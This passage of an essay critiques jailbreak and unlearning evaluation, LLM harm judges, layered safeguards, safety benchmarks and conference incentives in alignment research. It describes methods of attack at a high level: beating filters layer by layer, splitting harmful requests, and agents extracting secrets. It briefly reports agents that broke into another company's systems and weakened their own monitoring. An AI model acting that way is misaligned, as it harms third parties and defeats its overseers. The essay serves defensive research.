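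|---|---|---|---|
| The attacker succeeds if | the label is wrong | the answer is harmful, in someone's judgement | the model reveals what its developers tried to remove |
| The attacker may | change each pixel by up to ε | write anything | write anything and retrain the model |
| The usual way to find attacks | follow the gradient | human ingenuity, or a search through text | retrain the model or alter its internals |
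| The usual check | compare two labels | ask a person or another model | question the model about the subject |

Whether an answer is harmful is a matter of judgement, and non-experts can't easily tell whether instructions for a weapon would work. There is also no natural limit on the prompts an attacker can use, because a model should withhold such instructions whatever the prompt, whereas a large enough change to a photograph alters the right answer. Some prompts are still useless as tests, such as a request to repeat harmful text that the attacker has just typed in.

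Companies and hackers disagree about what counts as a jailbreak. Shortly after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, a hacker announced a jailbreak, and the company replied that it wasn't a real one, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*. That kind of dispute couldn't arise over the cat that a network labelled guacamole, because the label was clearly wrong.

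A simple count of harmful answers mixes two kinds of failure. The developers may never have taught the model to refuse the request, which is a failure of alignment, or an attack may have overcome a refusal the model had learned, which is a failure of robustness.

Jailbreaks are harder to solve than adversarial images because adversarial training needs a strong attack inside the training loop. PGD was good enough for images. Rando and colleagues write that the strongest text attacks came from people, who used stories and persuasion that are hard to find by optimisation. Developers could therefore train only against jailbreaks that somebody had already found.

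This part of the argument is now dated. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* introduced an automated technique that finds jailbreaks for the best-defended systems, and AI agents have started to invent attacks on language models. These attacks put the models now in use at risk, but they also give defence researchers the strong automated attacks they had been missing.

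Evaluation is harder partly because companies update their models without notice, so a researcher who repeats an experiment may be testing a different system. A defence can also score perfectly by refusing everything, and no single test set can measure how much less useful this makes the model.

Unlearning used to have an exact definition. If *A* is the training procedure, *D* the training data and *x* one item in it, an unlearning method *U* should satisfy

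$$U(A(D), x) \sim A(D \setminus \{x\})$$

which means that nobody could distinguish the result from a model trained without *x*. Retraining without *x* achieves this by definition. But the developers of a language model may want to remove a whole subject, such as biological weapons, and keep the rest of biology. There is no *x* to put into the formula, because the knowledge is spread over an unknown number of documents and overlaps with knowledge they want to keep.

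Researchers who study unlearning also often assume a stronger attacker, one who can retrain the model. They would never allow this with an image classifier, since anyone can retrain a classifier to fail. The natural way to test unlearning would be to compare the model with one that never saw the material, but training that second model can cost millions of dollars. Without it, researchers can only question the model, and a model that doesn't answer may still hold the knowledge in its weights.

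The comparison is a little unfair to the newer work, because deleting one item and deleting a whole subject are different goals, though both are called unlearning, and deleting a subject was never easy. Rando and colleagues make a stronger case about jailbreaks, where the lack of a clear measure has distorted results that other researchers rely on.

### Judges that raise false alarms

Most researchers score jailbreaks by using another language model to judge whether each answer is harmful. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested how well these judges work when a model is under attack. The researchers put 100 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard benchmark, to four open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, either directly or with one of four attacks. People then rated 6,642 of the answers that a judge called StrongREJECT had flagged as harmful. The ratings ran from 1 (outright refusal)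 to 5 (full compliance), and 3 or higher counted as harmful. The researchers reviewed 90 assignments by outside raters and agreed with 95% of the verdicts.

By the paper's counts, people considered 1,437 of these answers harmful and 5,205 harmless, although the paper swaps the two percentages. The first judge was therefore right about only 22% of the answers it flagged as harmful.

The researchers next tried four other judges on a balanced set of 2,746 answers, half of them harmful, so random guessing would score 50%. On average, the judges did little better. One of them got 45% right on direct requests to a Llama model and 58% on direct requests to a larger Gemma model. A stricter or looser threshold did not help. On the Llama model, another judge scored a random harmful answer above a random harmless one 48% to 64% of the time, depending on the attack. Taking a vote among the judges did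 not help either, because they tended to make the same mistakes.

False alarms favour attacks that try many times. Suppose that a judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in 1,000, and that an attack counts as successful if the judge flags any of its *N* attempts. If the model never gives a harmful answer, the attack still succeeds with probability

$$1 - 0.999^N$$

which is about 10% for 100 attempts and more than 99.9% for 10,000. One of the attacks in the study, Best-of-N, makes up to 10,000 attempts. On one model it appeared to be the best attack, and it became the worst when the researchers multiplied each success rate by the share of alarms that were correct.

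The title's comparison to a coin needs some care, because one judge had already flagged every answer in the sample as harmful. The sample therefore left out plain refusals, which are easy to recognise and make up most of a model's answers under attack. The other judges would surely do much better on those. The study also can't show how many harmful answers the first judge missed. But a published success rate is a count of flagged answers, so false alarms inflate it. The raters were also lenient toward the attacks, since they counted an answer as harmful if the model tried to comply, even when its instructions would not work.

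Weak attacks made image defences look better than they were. With language models, unreliable judges can instead inflate the measured success of attacks. They can also make a defence look better than it is, for instance when the defence filters answers with a model similar to the judge.

### A contest over success rates

Many jailbreak papers compete on these success rates. In *Do not write that jailbreak paper* (2025), a post on the conference site ICLR Blogposts, Javier Rando complains that jailbreaks have become "a new sort of ImageNet competition", referring to the contest in which teams tried to label photographs more accurately each year. He objects to papers that vary a kind of attack already known to work, such as role-play, and report a gain of 5%. Researchers who test defences still use the original GCG rather than its slightly better successors, which suggests to him that the improvements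 were worth little. With judges this unreliable, some of the reported improvements may not be real.

Rando would rather see researchers break systems that their designers claim are robust, or look for weaknesses in new kinds of systems. Colleagues told him that incremental papers also bring people into the field and build knowledge that may lead to a breakthrough. He largely agreed, but thought the same people could do more good on other problems.

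Some defences for language models have also failed against modified versions of the attacks they were first tested on. Circuit Breakers, a well-known defence, trains a model to produce nonsense when it begins to process harmful content. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) recounts that Leo Schwinn and Simon Geisler made three changes to an attack from the defence's original evaluation and then succeeded every time against both released models.

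Researchers have applied some of the lessons from image research to language models. *Revisiting JBShield* calls adaptive evaluation a prerequisite for credible claims about the safety of language models, and Limbach, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) have proposed an attack that anyone could run unchanged against any model, much like AutoAttack for images. However, the attack uses an automated judge of harmfulness, so the judge's errors affect its results. The thirteen image defences broken in 2020 are also a reason for caution, since most had survived their designers' own adaptive attacks.

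### Whether the attackers are real this time

Rando and colleagues consider opposing arguments, including that the problems look harder because researchers have finally moved on from toy problems. Researchers could have defined an equivalent of the norm ball for text, for example by letting the attacker add only a short string to a fixed request, but they mostly chose not to.

Much of what Gilmer and colleagues criticized in 2018 doesn't apply to attacks on chatbots. A person can type anything into a chatbot, so a threat model that allows any prompt is realistic. Real people also have harmful aims. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) lists cases in which lone actors used language models to plan shootings and bombings, terrorist groups used them in their operations, and states used them for cyberattacks. It doesn't report how many of these users had to get past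 a safeguard, and users don't need a jailbreak if the model helps them without one.

The same paper has better evidence that people use jailbreaks. Timm and colleagues, who work with FAR.AI, adapted most of their attacks from public sources, including forums and chat servers where people share and improve them. In its announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI estimates that a person could find some of the ingredients in about fifteen minutes with a search engine.

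Most of these are made by hand, like the blurred company logos that phishers used. The old complaint therefore no longer applies to the attacker, but it still partly applies to papers on computed strings, because an attacker has little reason to compute a string when a story from a forum works. That could change as companies block the stories. The UK institute developed its automated technique because manual attacks on the best-defended systems had come to require so much time and expertise.

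### Forbidden outputs and layers of safeguards

Another reply is that jailbreaks should be easier to stop than adversarial images, because a chatbot only has to avoid certain outputs altogether. An image classifier must output "guacamole" for a picture of guacamole and never for a picture of a cat, so whether the output is correct depends on the image.

*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (April 2026) tested defences by giving models secrets to protect and having an AI agent try to extract them over hundreds of rounds, learning from each failure. Across nine set-ups and more than 20,000 attacks, every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually broke. The only defence that held was ordinary software that checked each answer before the user saw it, which let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks.

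The designers of that filter had the advantage of knowing exactly what the secrets were. Nobody can write down every way to explain how to build a weapon, and Rando and colleagues point out that an attacker can split a harmful request into questions that look harmless. The reply is right about outputs that developers can specify precisely, but those are a small part of what they want to prevent.

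Companies therefore put several imperfect safeguards around a model, such as filters on its inputs and outputs. Suppose there are three safeguards, each stops 99% of jailbreaks, and they fail independently. Then one jailbreak in a million gets through. But an attacker who can tell which safeguard stopped them can work on one at a time. If the tricks that beat each safeguard still work when combined, the attacker needs about 100 attempts per safeguard, or 300 in all. FAR.AI built an attack that defeats a series of filters layer by layer, and describes it on its *model evaluation* page.

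A company can make its layered defenses much harder to get past by not revealing which layer refused a request, as Facebook does with its spam filters. Rando and colleagues accept that layers and secrecy protect users, but object that the secrecy also stops researchers from measuring how strong the protection is.

### Whether newer models are harder to attack

Some models now take much longer to break, which is the best evidence against the claim of no progress. The UK AI Security Institute found a fortyfold difference in the expert effort needed to jailbreak two models released six months apart. The times were about 10 minutes and 7 hours, according to the institute's Xander Davies, whose team still broke every system it tested.

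In *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025) attributes the gains to money and effort rather than to more intelligent models. Across the models his team had tested, general ability scores explained only about 10% of the variation in resistance. Protection was also uneven within a single model, evidently because companies had strengthened it most against the requests that worried them most. One model took about 5 hours to jailbreak for requests about biological weapons and about 10 minutes for other harmful requests.

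Timm and colleagues compared four leading models in July 2026. They split known jailbreaks into 67 components and recombined them, 1,000 times at random and 500 times with expert guidance. A combination counted as a universal jailbreak if it worked on more than 75% of the harmful requests in at least one of five areas, such as chemical weapons or cyberattacks.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random attempts | In 500 expert-guided attempts | Average cost of finding one at random |
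|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |

Two companies had therefore made their models resistant to a large family of attacks that still worked easily on the other two. This is real progress, more than the title of the paper by Rando and colleagues suggests. But newer models weren't automatically more resistant. Grok 4.5 had none of the universal jailbreaks for biological weapons that experts had found in Grok 4.3, but in the other four areas it had as many or more.

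The zeros are harder to interpret than the large numbers. A thousand failures in a row are consistent with a success rate of up to about 0.3%. The components can form more than 10<sup>8</sup> combinations. If the 1,000 were a uniform sample of these, as many as 300,000 universal jailbreaks could remain.

The test also left out every attack that adapts to the model's responses, including the UK institute's automated technique. FAR.AI itself calls the leaderboard "a floor, not a clean bill of health". The test is closer to AutoAttack than to an adaptive evaluation, so neither zero result is evidence that an adaptive attacker would fail.

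The companies' own reports from 2026 show improvement on some tests but not others. In June, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5, a close relative of Fable 5, had the best result yet on an outside benchmark for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a model reads. On attacks against AI agents overall, it was about level with two earlier models. Anthropic also reported that Sonnet 5 resisted prompt injection better than Sonnet 4.6, but that a later model, Mythos 5.1, gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models. Results on such requests mostly describe the average case, so a company can improve them by blocking common attacks and still leave a rare one that works every time.

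Patching a known jailbreak also doesn't guarantee protection against variants. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) say in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they hear about it, but that researchers have no safe and reliable way to report one. KataGo's developer could also fix known attacks, but the program kept losing to variants. Language models may do better than KataGo because a company can add filters and watch for suspicious users as well as retrain the model. According to The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, Adam Gleave, who worked on the Go attacks, has recently become less pessimistic about defences against misuse.

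Average resistance to attacks has improved a great deal at the companies that invested in it. Rando and colleagues are still largely right about the worst case, since skilled attackers have kept finding attacks that work, though it now takes them much longer.

### A measurement that would show progress

The resources needed to break a system are a better measure of progress than attack success rates, because they can increase even while every system remains breakable. The leaderboard measures the resources needed for an attack that its designers chose in advance. A more important measure is what a skilled attacker would need to break the system by studying the finished defence and designing an attack for it.

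To measure that, a company would have to freeze a model together with its safeguards and keep the frozen version available to outside researchers for several years. Success should not depend on a judge, so the researchers could plant invented secrets or facts and have a program check whether an attack had extracted them. Invented facts could also be used to test unlearning. Researchers could train two small models, one with the facts and one without, make the first unlearn them, and see whether an attacker could tell the two apart. The attacks would first have to pass tests with known solutions, like those of 2023, so that nobody mistook a weak attack for a strong defence. The researchers would also record how many ordinary requests the system refused.

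They would then attack the same frozen system every year with the newest methods and publish what the first reusable success cost. An invented secret is much simpler than a dangerous subject, so a good result would not prove that a model was safe. Rando and colleagues still argue for starting with narrow problems like this, since researchers who can't solve them have little hope with vaguer ones. If the cost stayed high for several years against attacks the designers had never seen, the defence would have achieved what almost no image defence did. If the cost fell sharply within a year, the system had probably learned to resist only the attacks known when it was built.

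## Whether the main venues would do the same to alignment research

A researcher who attacked the same frozen system every year might have little to publish until an attack succeeded, so whether anyone does this work depends partly on what the main conferences reward. In February 2020, Carlini and three colleagues had just broken thirteen published defences, and he tried to explain why those conferences kept accepting defences that did not work.

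He wasn't worried about the flawed papers that researchers only post online, since the conferences reject many of those. He gave three reasons why the conferences accepted other flawed papers. One is that testing a defence properly is hard, especially for people who come from machine learning and aren't used to thinking like an attacker.

Another problem is a shortage of qualified reviewers. ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS had each recently received between fifty and a hundred defences, so a few were likely to go only to reviewers who would miss their flaws. Suppose each paper has three reviewers and half of these reviewers could spot a weak test. Then one paper in eight, or about 9 out of 75, gets no capable reviewer. If only 30% could, the number rises to about 26.

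The last reason is that designers gain nothing by breaking their own work. A team that spends six months on a defence and then defeats it has a negative result, which conferences don't usually accept. Carlini didn't think anyone tested a defence badly on purpose, but good attacks take time and nobody required them.

This can fill a conference with broken defences even if many teams are careful. Suppose 100 teams each build a defence and only 5 work. Half of the teams test theirs thoroughly and drop it if it fails, while the others run weak tests and submit. The conference then receives the 5 working defences and about 47 broken ones. About 90% of the submissions are broken, which is only slightly better than the 95% there would have been if nobody had tested anything.

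Carlini's biggest concern was that reviewers rejected modest claims. As far as he could tell, they accepted a defence only if its designers said it worked under every threat model, preferably with very high accuracy. He knew of good papers that claimed less, for example that a defence worked against an attacker with limited access, but no conference would accept them. He thought basically every paper that claimed to cover every threat model was wrong, so reviewers who insisted on that claim were selecting for mistakes. This is a well-informed impression, as he didn't count the rejected papers.

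### The inference to alignment

Alignment researchers now publish at the same conferences. The worry that their subject will go the same way rests on three claims:

1. Reviewers need something they can assess, so conferences favour problems with a number to improve.
2. Researchers compete to improve the number, even when doing so no longer serves the purpose they chose it for.
3. Newcomers take up the competition without the concern that started it, and the concern drops out.

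Research on small perturbations fits this description fairly well. Robust accuracy was easy to report, researchers competed to improve it with hundreds of defences, and many papers justified the work by describing attackers nobody had seen. But one case can't show that conferences do this to every subject.

The shortage of reviewers is a separate danger, and it has probably worsened. According to Paper Copilot's *ICLR 2026 statistics* (2026), submissions to ICLR rose from 11,672 in 2025 to 19,814 in 2026. The general AI conference run by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) received nearly 29,000 papers for its 2026 main track and reviewed almost twice as many as the year before. More authors also means more potential reviewers, but many of them will be new to reviewing.

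### What the main conferences accept

*How much of ML research is about AI safety* gives the best available count of safety papers. It used a language model to classify, by title and abstract, all 55,794 papers that ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS accepted from 2019 to 2026, excluding NeurIPS 2026. The model classed 2,328 of them, or 4.2%, as work on AI safety. The share rose from 0.3% in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026. ICLR and ICML 2026 accepted 999 of the safety papers, or 43%.

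If the main venues accepted safety papers at ICLR's overall rate of 27%, they received about 3,700 of them. That is far more than the 50 to 100 defences per conference that Carlini thought too many for the available experts, though safety papers cover many subjects and so draw on a wider pool of reviewers.

| Subject | Papers, 2019–2026 | Share of safety papers |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) | 657 | 28% |
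| Alignment training | 457 | 20% |
| Adversarial robustness | 298 | 13% |
| Red-teaming (attacking a model to find its faults) | 286 | 12% |
| Safeguards | 199 | 9% |
| Scalable oversight | 164 | 7% |
| Scheming and deception | 34 | 1.5% |
| Control (limiting the harm a misaligned model could do) | 9 | 0.4% |
| Model organisms (models that researchers train to misbehave so as to study them) | 5 | 0.2% |

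Adversarial robustness, red-teaming and safeguards together make up a third of the total. These subjects are the closest to the old research on attacks and defences, and the most likely to have the same problems.

The table only weakly supports the claim that conferences favour research that can be measured numerically. Interpretability is the largest subject even though its researchers have no agreed measure like robust accuracy, and control is nearly absent even though it is easy to measure how often a monitor catches a model that tries to sabotage its task. Novelty better explains some of the small figures, since several of these subjects barely existed before 2023. The count also covers only accepted papers, so we can't tell from it whether reviewers rejected work on control or researchers never submitted it. The boundary between safety and neighbouring subjects, such as reducing a model's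 factual errors, is also unclear.

#### AAAI's alignment track

AAAI has gone further than the other conferences and given alignment its own track. In its call for the 2026 track, AAAI (2025) said it wanted to put alignment problems on the same level as traditional research on AI capabilities. The topics included governance and the control of superintelligent systems. Reviewers had to judge whether a paper addressed a central problem of safe and aligned AI, and whether its tests were good enough to prove the method was useful.

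The track's contents list in the AAAI (2026) proceedings has 106 papers on about 980 pages. The previous year's track takes up 586 pages (AAAI, 2025). If the papers were equally long in both years, the 2025 track had about 63 papers.

Judging by their titles, roughly a fifth of the 2026 papers concern attacks, defences or robustness, and at least ten refine methods for training models on human preferences. About ten deal with deception, human oversight or how misalignment arises. The track also accepted philosophical papers and policy proposals, including one on incident reporting, so its reviewers did not require every paper to beat an earlier score.

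But judging by their titles, some of the papers have little to do with alignment as safety researchers use the word. They include a benchmark for Chinese essay writing, a test of how well models perceive colour, and a system for diagnosing melanoma. Another proposes a "shape-realism alignment metric" for judging three-dimensional models, which uses "alignment" in a different sense. So a separate track with a relevance test didn't keep the subject narrow, though without the rejected submissions we can't tell how hard the reviewers tried.

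### Whether safety scores track general ability

A safety benchmark can lose its purpose when anyone can improve their score just by building a bigger model. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested how many safety benchmarks have this flaw. The title is their term for presenting a gain in general ability as a gain in safety.

They gave each of 26 chat models a single ability score, a weighted sum of its results on twelve benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning. The weights were chosen to capture as much of the variation between models as possible, and the score captured 71% of it. They then measured how closely models' ranks on a safety benchmark matched their ranks on this score. For comparison, pairs of ability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5%. For image classifiers, they used accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs as the ability score.

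About half of the safety benchmarks largely tracked ability. Two tests of how much people like a model's answers, which companies use as measures of alignment, had correlations of 79% and 62%. A popular test of truthfulness had 81%. Adversarial robustness gave mixed results:

| Test | What the model faces | Correlation with ability |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-A | Unaltered photographs that classifiers find hard | 98% |
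| ANLI | Questions that people wrote to fool older language models | 82% |
| AdvGLUE | Text with typos, paraphrases and other changes | 66% |
| PGD on ImageNet | Perturbations of up to 8/255 | −42% |
| TAP | Jailbreaks written by another language model | −43% |
| Human jailbreaks | Jailbreak templates found in use | −31% |
| GCG | Computed strings | −28% |

A negative figure means that more capable models tended to do worse. With 26 models, a correlation between about −39% and 39% could easily arise by chance, so the last two rows show only that greater capability didn't clearly help.

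Norm-ball robustness passes this test. Among the 63 adversarially trained classifiers that Ren and colleagues compared, those that were more accurate on ordinary photographs were not more robust, so nobody could pass off a more accurate classifier as a safer one. Yet critics of the field attacked this measure most. It captured a real and distinct property, but one that mattered less for security and alignment than many papers implied. Ren and colleagues accept that a low correlation does not indicate whether a benchmark is good, so alignment research could pass their test and still overstate the importance of what it measures.

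Their results do show how a measure can stop doing its job as more people use it. The Brier score is a common measure of whether a model's stated confidence can be trusted, and lower scores are better. For a model that always states confidence *c* and is right with frequency *p*, it averages

$$(p-c)^2 + p(1-p)$$

The first term measures how far the model's confidence is from its accuracy, and the second depends only on its accuracy. A model that is right 60% of the time with 60% confidence scores 0.24. One that is right 90% of the time with 99% confidence scores 0.098. This lower score looks much better, although the model is wrong ten times as often as its confidence implies. The score works well for comparing two ways of adjusting the same model, because they usually don't change its accuracy. Across different language models, however, it had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, while a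 measure that leaves out the second term had a correlation of only 20%.

Researchers could agree to use such scores only on a fixed model, but Ren and colleagues found that such agreements tend to weaken over time. Early papers on blurred and noisy photographs used measures that corrected for a model's general ability, but later papers used measures that did not. Google DeepMind reported half of a bias test as a safety result, although the test's creators had included that half only to check reading comprehension.

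This is good evidence that safety benchmarks can drift from their purpose, but the correlations need careful interpretation. A more capable model may really be more truthful, and companies that can afford the most computing can probably also afford the most safety training. The chat models are also from 2024 or earlier. Ren and colleagues' further conclusion, that alignment theory is a counterproductive guide for research, doesn't follow, because a benchmark can be a poor measure of a sound idea.

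#### Whether to measure less or more

In *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025) call for better metrics rather than fewer. They blame the slow progress on image defences largely on researchers who chased higher scores without rigorous testing. For language models, they recommend narrow tasks where success is indisputable, such as getting a model to use a slur. They also suggest building a model that reveals a key only when it receives a secret input. Like the 2023 tests with known solutions, this would expose a weak attack.

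They also list the main objection, that a simplified task can stop resembling real threats. Image defences that did well against changes within a norm ball failed when someone changed the colours. More recently, people got leading language models to comply with harmful requests just by rephrasing them in the past tense, a weakness that automatic attacks had not revealed. Narrow tasks are therefore a sound way to test whether an attack or defence works, but they cannot show whether it is worth having. Much of the confusion over norm balls came from papers that treated an answer to one of these questions as an answer to both.

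### Whether the original concern drops out

In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) reviewed what AI safety research, most of it peer-reviewed, had covered up to November 2023. Their searches found almost 2,800 papers, and they kept the 383 that focused on AI, were motivated partly by the need for safe algorithms, and had lessons beyond a single application.

They sorted these papers into eight kinds of risk. The largest group concerned noise and outliers, such as wrong labels in the training data or corrupted inputs. The second largest concerned systems that people can't monitor or understand. Models whose goals differ from people's preferences fell mostly under "lack of control enforcement", the fourth largest group, and adversarial attacks came sixth. The smallest group included systems that seize control of their own reward, systems that resist correction, and threats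 to human existence. *From Doomsday to Due Diligence* (Kasirzadeh, 2025) adds that about two-thirds of the papers proposed or tested a practical remedy and only a very small fraction dealt explicitly with extinction.

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh take this as good news, though someone who worries mainly about powerful systems with the wrong goals could take it as proof that peer review had filtered that worry out. They see AI safety as the latest branch of safety engineering, alongside aviation and nuclear power, and think that tying it to extinction drives away useful people. One objection is that today's fixes will not work on superintelligent systems. Kasirzadeh replies that aircraft inspection also started simple and developed strict rules over decades of learning from failures. The comparison is weaker for a failure that leaves nobody able to learn from it.

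The review can't show whether the concern dropped out, because it didn't track researchers or subjects over time to see whether motives changed. Many of the researchers probably never had the concern. A statistician who studies wrong labels may honestly describe the work as safety research without having dropped an earlier concern. The review's method also favoured such work, because "robust" was one of its three search terms for safety, and it left out online forums and most papers that hadn't been peer reviewed, where much of the research on misaligned goals appears.

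Newcomers could still change alignment research by outnumbering the people already working on it. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* found links to a known safety organisation or funder in 5 of the 9 safety papers it counted from 2019, but in only 150 of 954 (16%) from 2026. The method misses an estimated tenth of these links, which would barely alter the figure. Most of the growth therefore comes from people outside the groups that first worried about alignment, much as most papers on adversarial examples came from people with no particular interest in AI safety. As reviewers, these outsiders will increasingly decide what counts as a contribution, though they may care about alignment as much as anyone.

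The three claims are not equally well supported. Conferences accept plenty of alignment work that has no agreed score, but measures do often lose their purpose. It is still unclear whether the original concern is disappearing or has only been joined by others.

### Work inside companies

Alignment is better placed than robustness was in one way. The people who build the most widely used models also do much of the research on controlling them, and they need methods that work on those models whatever reviewers think, so conferences have less influence over them. But at most a tenth of the 2,328 safety papers had an author from Google DeepMind (107 papers), OpenAI (74) or Anthropic (51).

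The misbehaviour is also no longer hypothetical. In 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into another company's systems during a test, and that in two other cases agents had weakened the monitoring they were under. A researcher who proposes a new safeguard can now be asked whether it would have stopped a known incident. In 2018 Gilmer and colleagues asked researchers who had published defences for a real incident of this kind, and could not find one that involved invisible changes to an image.

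Real failures don't guarantee useful research, though. Adversarial examples were real too, and anyone could produce one on a laptop. But the records of what a company's agents did belong to the company, so outsiders have to study simplified versions of the incidents. A simplified version can become the standard research problem in place of the real one, as the norm ball did for adversarial examples.

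Companies have their own reasons to overstate their results. Ren and colleagues name public relations as one source of safetywashing, along with grant applications and the habit of counting anything by a famous safety researcher as safety research. Schwinn and colleagues compare academics to independent hackers who test other people's systems, because academics have no product to protect. If alignment research moved entirely into companies, it would no longer be shaped by the conferences' incentives, but it would lose most of these testers.

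### The cost of staying outside

Alignment researchers have long published on forums and on their employers' websites, which is fast and lets them take up questions that no conference would recognise. The founders of a planned journal describe the drawbacks in *An alignment journal*. A few popular posts attract close scrutiny, but most get little expert attention, and universities don't reward experts for providing it. Workshops have poor quality filters and don't give young researchers a formal publication. People who explain AI risks to the public also prefer to cite peer-reviewed work.

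The founders have an interest in promoting their journal, but the history of robustness research partly supports them. Conferences accepted many broken defences, but they also gave other researchers a reason to attack those defences, because the attacks could be published too. Designers often published their code, which made the attacks possible. A claim in a forum post can stay unrefuted for years because nobody gains from checking it. On the other hand, Carlini published his diagnosis of peer review on his own website, and it is hard to see which conference track would have accepted it.

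The journal is meant to combine the two. In an earlier announcement, also called *An alignment journal*, its founders promised fast review by paid reviewers, who would get credit for their work and write an abstract giving their assessment of the paper. According to *The Alignment Journal*, the managing editors Jess Riedel and Dan MacKinlay run the project, and a board of senior researchers makes the scholarly decisions. Paying reviewers directly addresses the shortage of them. But the journal has no track record yet, and it would have to attract experts whom companies pay much more.

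### Remedies

In *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (2025), the first version of their position paper, Rando, Zhang and colleagues suggest that every paper should declare whether it studies a real security problem or aims at scientific understanding. Reviewers would then judge it by that aim. A security paper could tackle a vague problem if the danger was clear, while a scientific paper would need a precisely defined question. This would have helped with the norm ball, since reviewers could have asked who the attacker was whenever a paper claimed a security benefit. But researchers judge the importance of their own work poorly, as colleagues told Rando after his post on ICLR Blogposts, so the declaration helps only if reviewers are willing to challenge it.

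NeurIPS (2026) has tried something similar. It asked authors to assign each paper to one of five types, including general, theory, work inspired by a particular real-world use, and negative results. The negative results type directly addresses Carlini's complaint that designers can't publish their failures. It covers papers whose main contribution is "understanding a negative result", so a team whose defence broke would have to explain why, which is more useful than just reporting the failure. NeurIPS expects most submissions to fall under the general type, according to its reviewing guidelines. These rules were new in 2026, and it is too early to say whether they have changed what gets accepted.

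Reviewers already accept narrow claims that come with a proof. AAAI's 2026 alignment track, for example, included a paper on certifying robustness to attacks that change a small number of pixels. But no main conference appears to have told reviewers that, when claims lack a proof, they should prefer a modest result with a strong test to a sweeping one with a weak test. Such guidance would be easy to add, and it would address the fault that worried Carlini most.

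The most demanding proposal is to have outsiders attack a method before a conference accepts it. Only competitions have tried this. In the 2017 contest, independent attacks exposed a weakness in the winning defence that its designers might never have reported. The contest to distinguish birds from bicycles never moved beyond its warm-up stage. Carlini says he can judge a defence in two days, so judging the 50 to 100 defences submitted to each conference would have taken an expert 100 to 200 days.

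Schwinn and colleagues expect attacks by outside researchers to become rarer, because language models cost more to run and are harder to attack than image classifiers. If so, broken defences for language models will go uncorrected for longer than those for image classifiers did. AI agents that carry out attacks should work against this trend by making attacks cheap enough to run on every submission.

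Alignment methods would need other kinds of attack. For an interpretability method, an outsider could train a model with a hidden behavior and see whether the method's designers find it. For a monitor, the outsider could train a model to evade it. Either test would address all three of Carlini's causes, since the outsider would have the skill and motive that designers and reviewers often lack. Neither test would catch a method that works perfectly on a problem nobody needs solved, so reviewers would still have to ask what the result is for.
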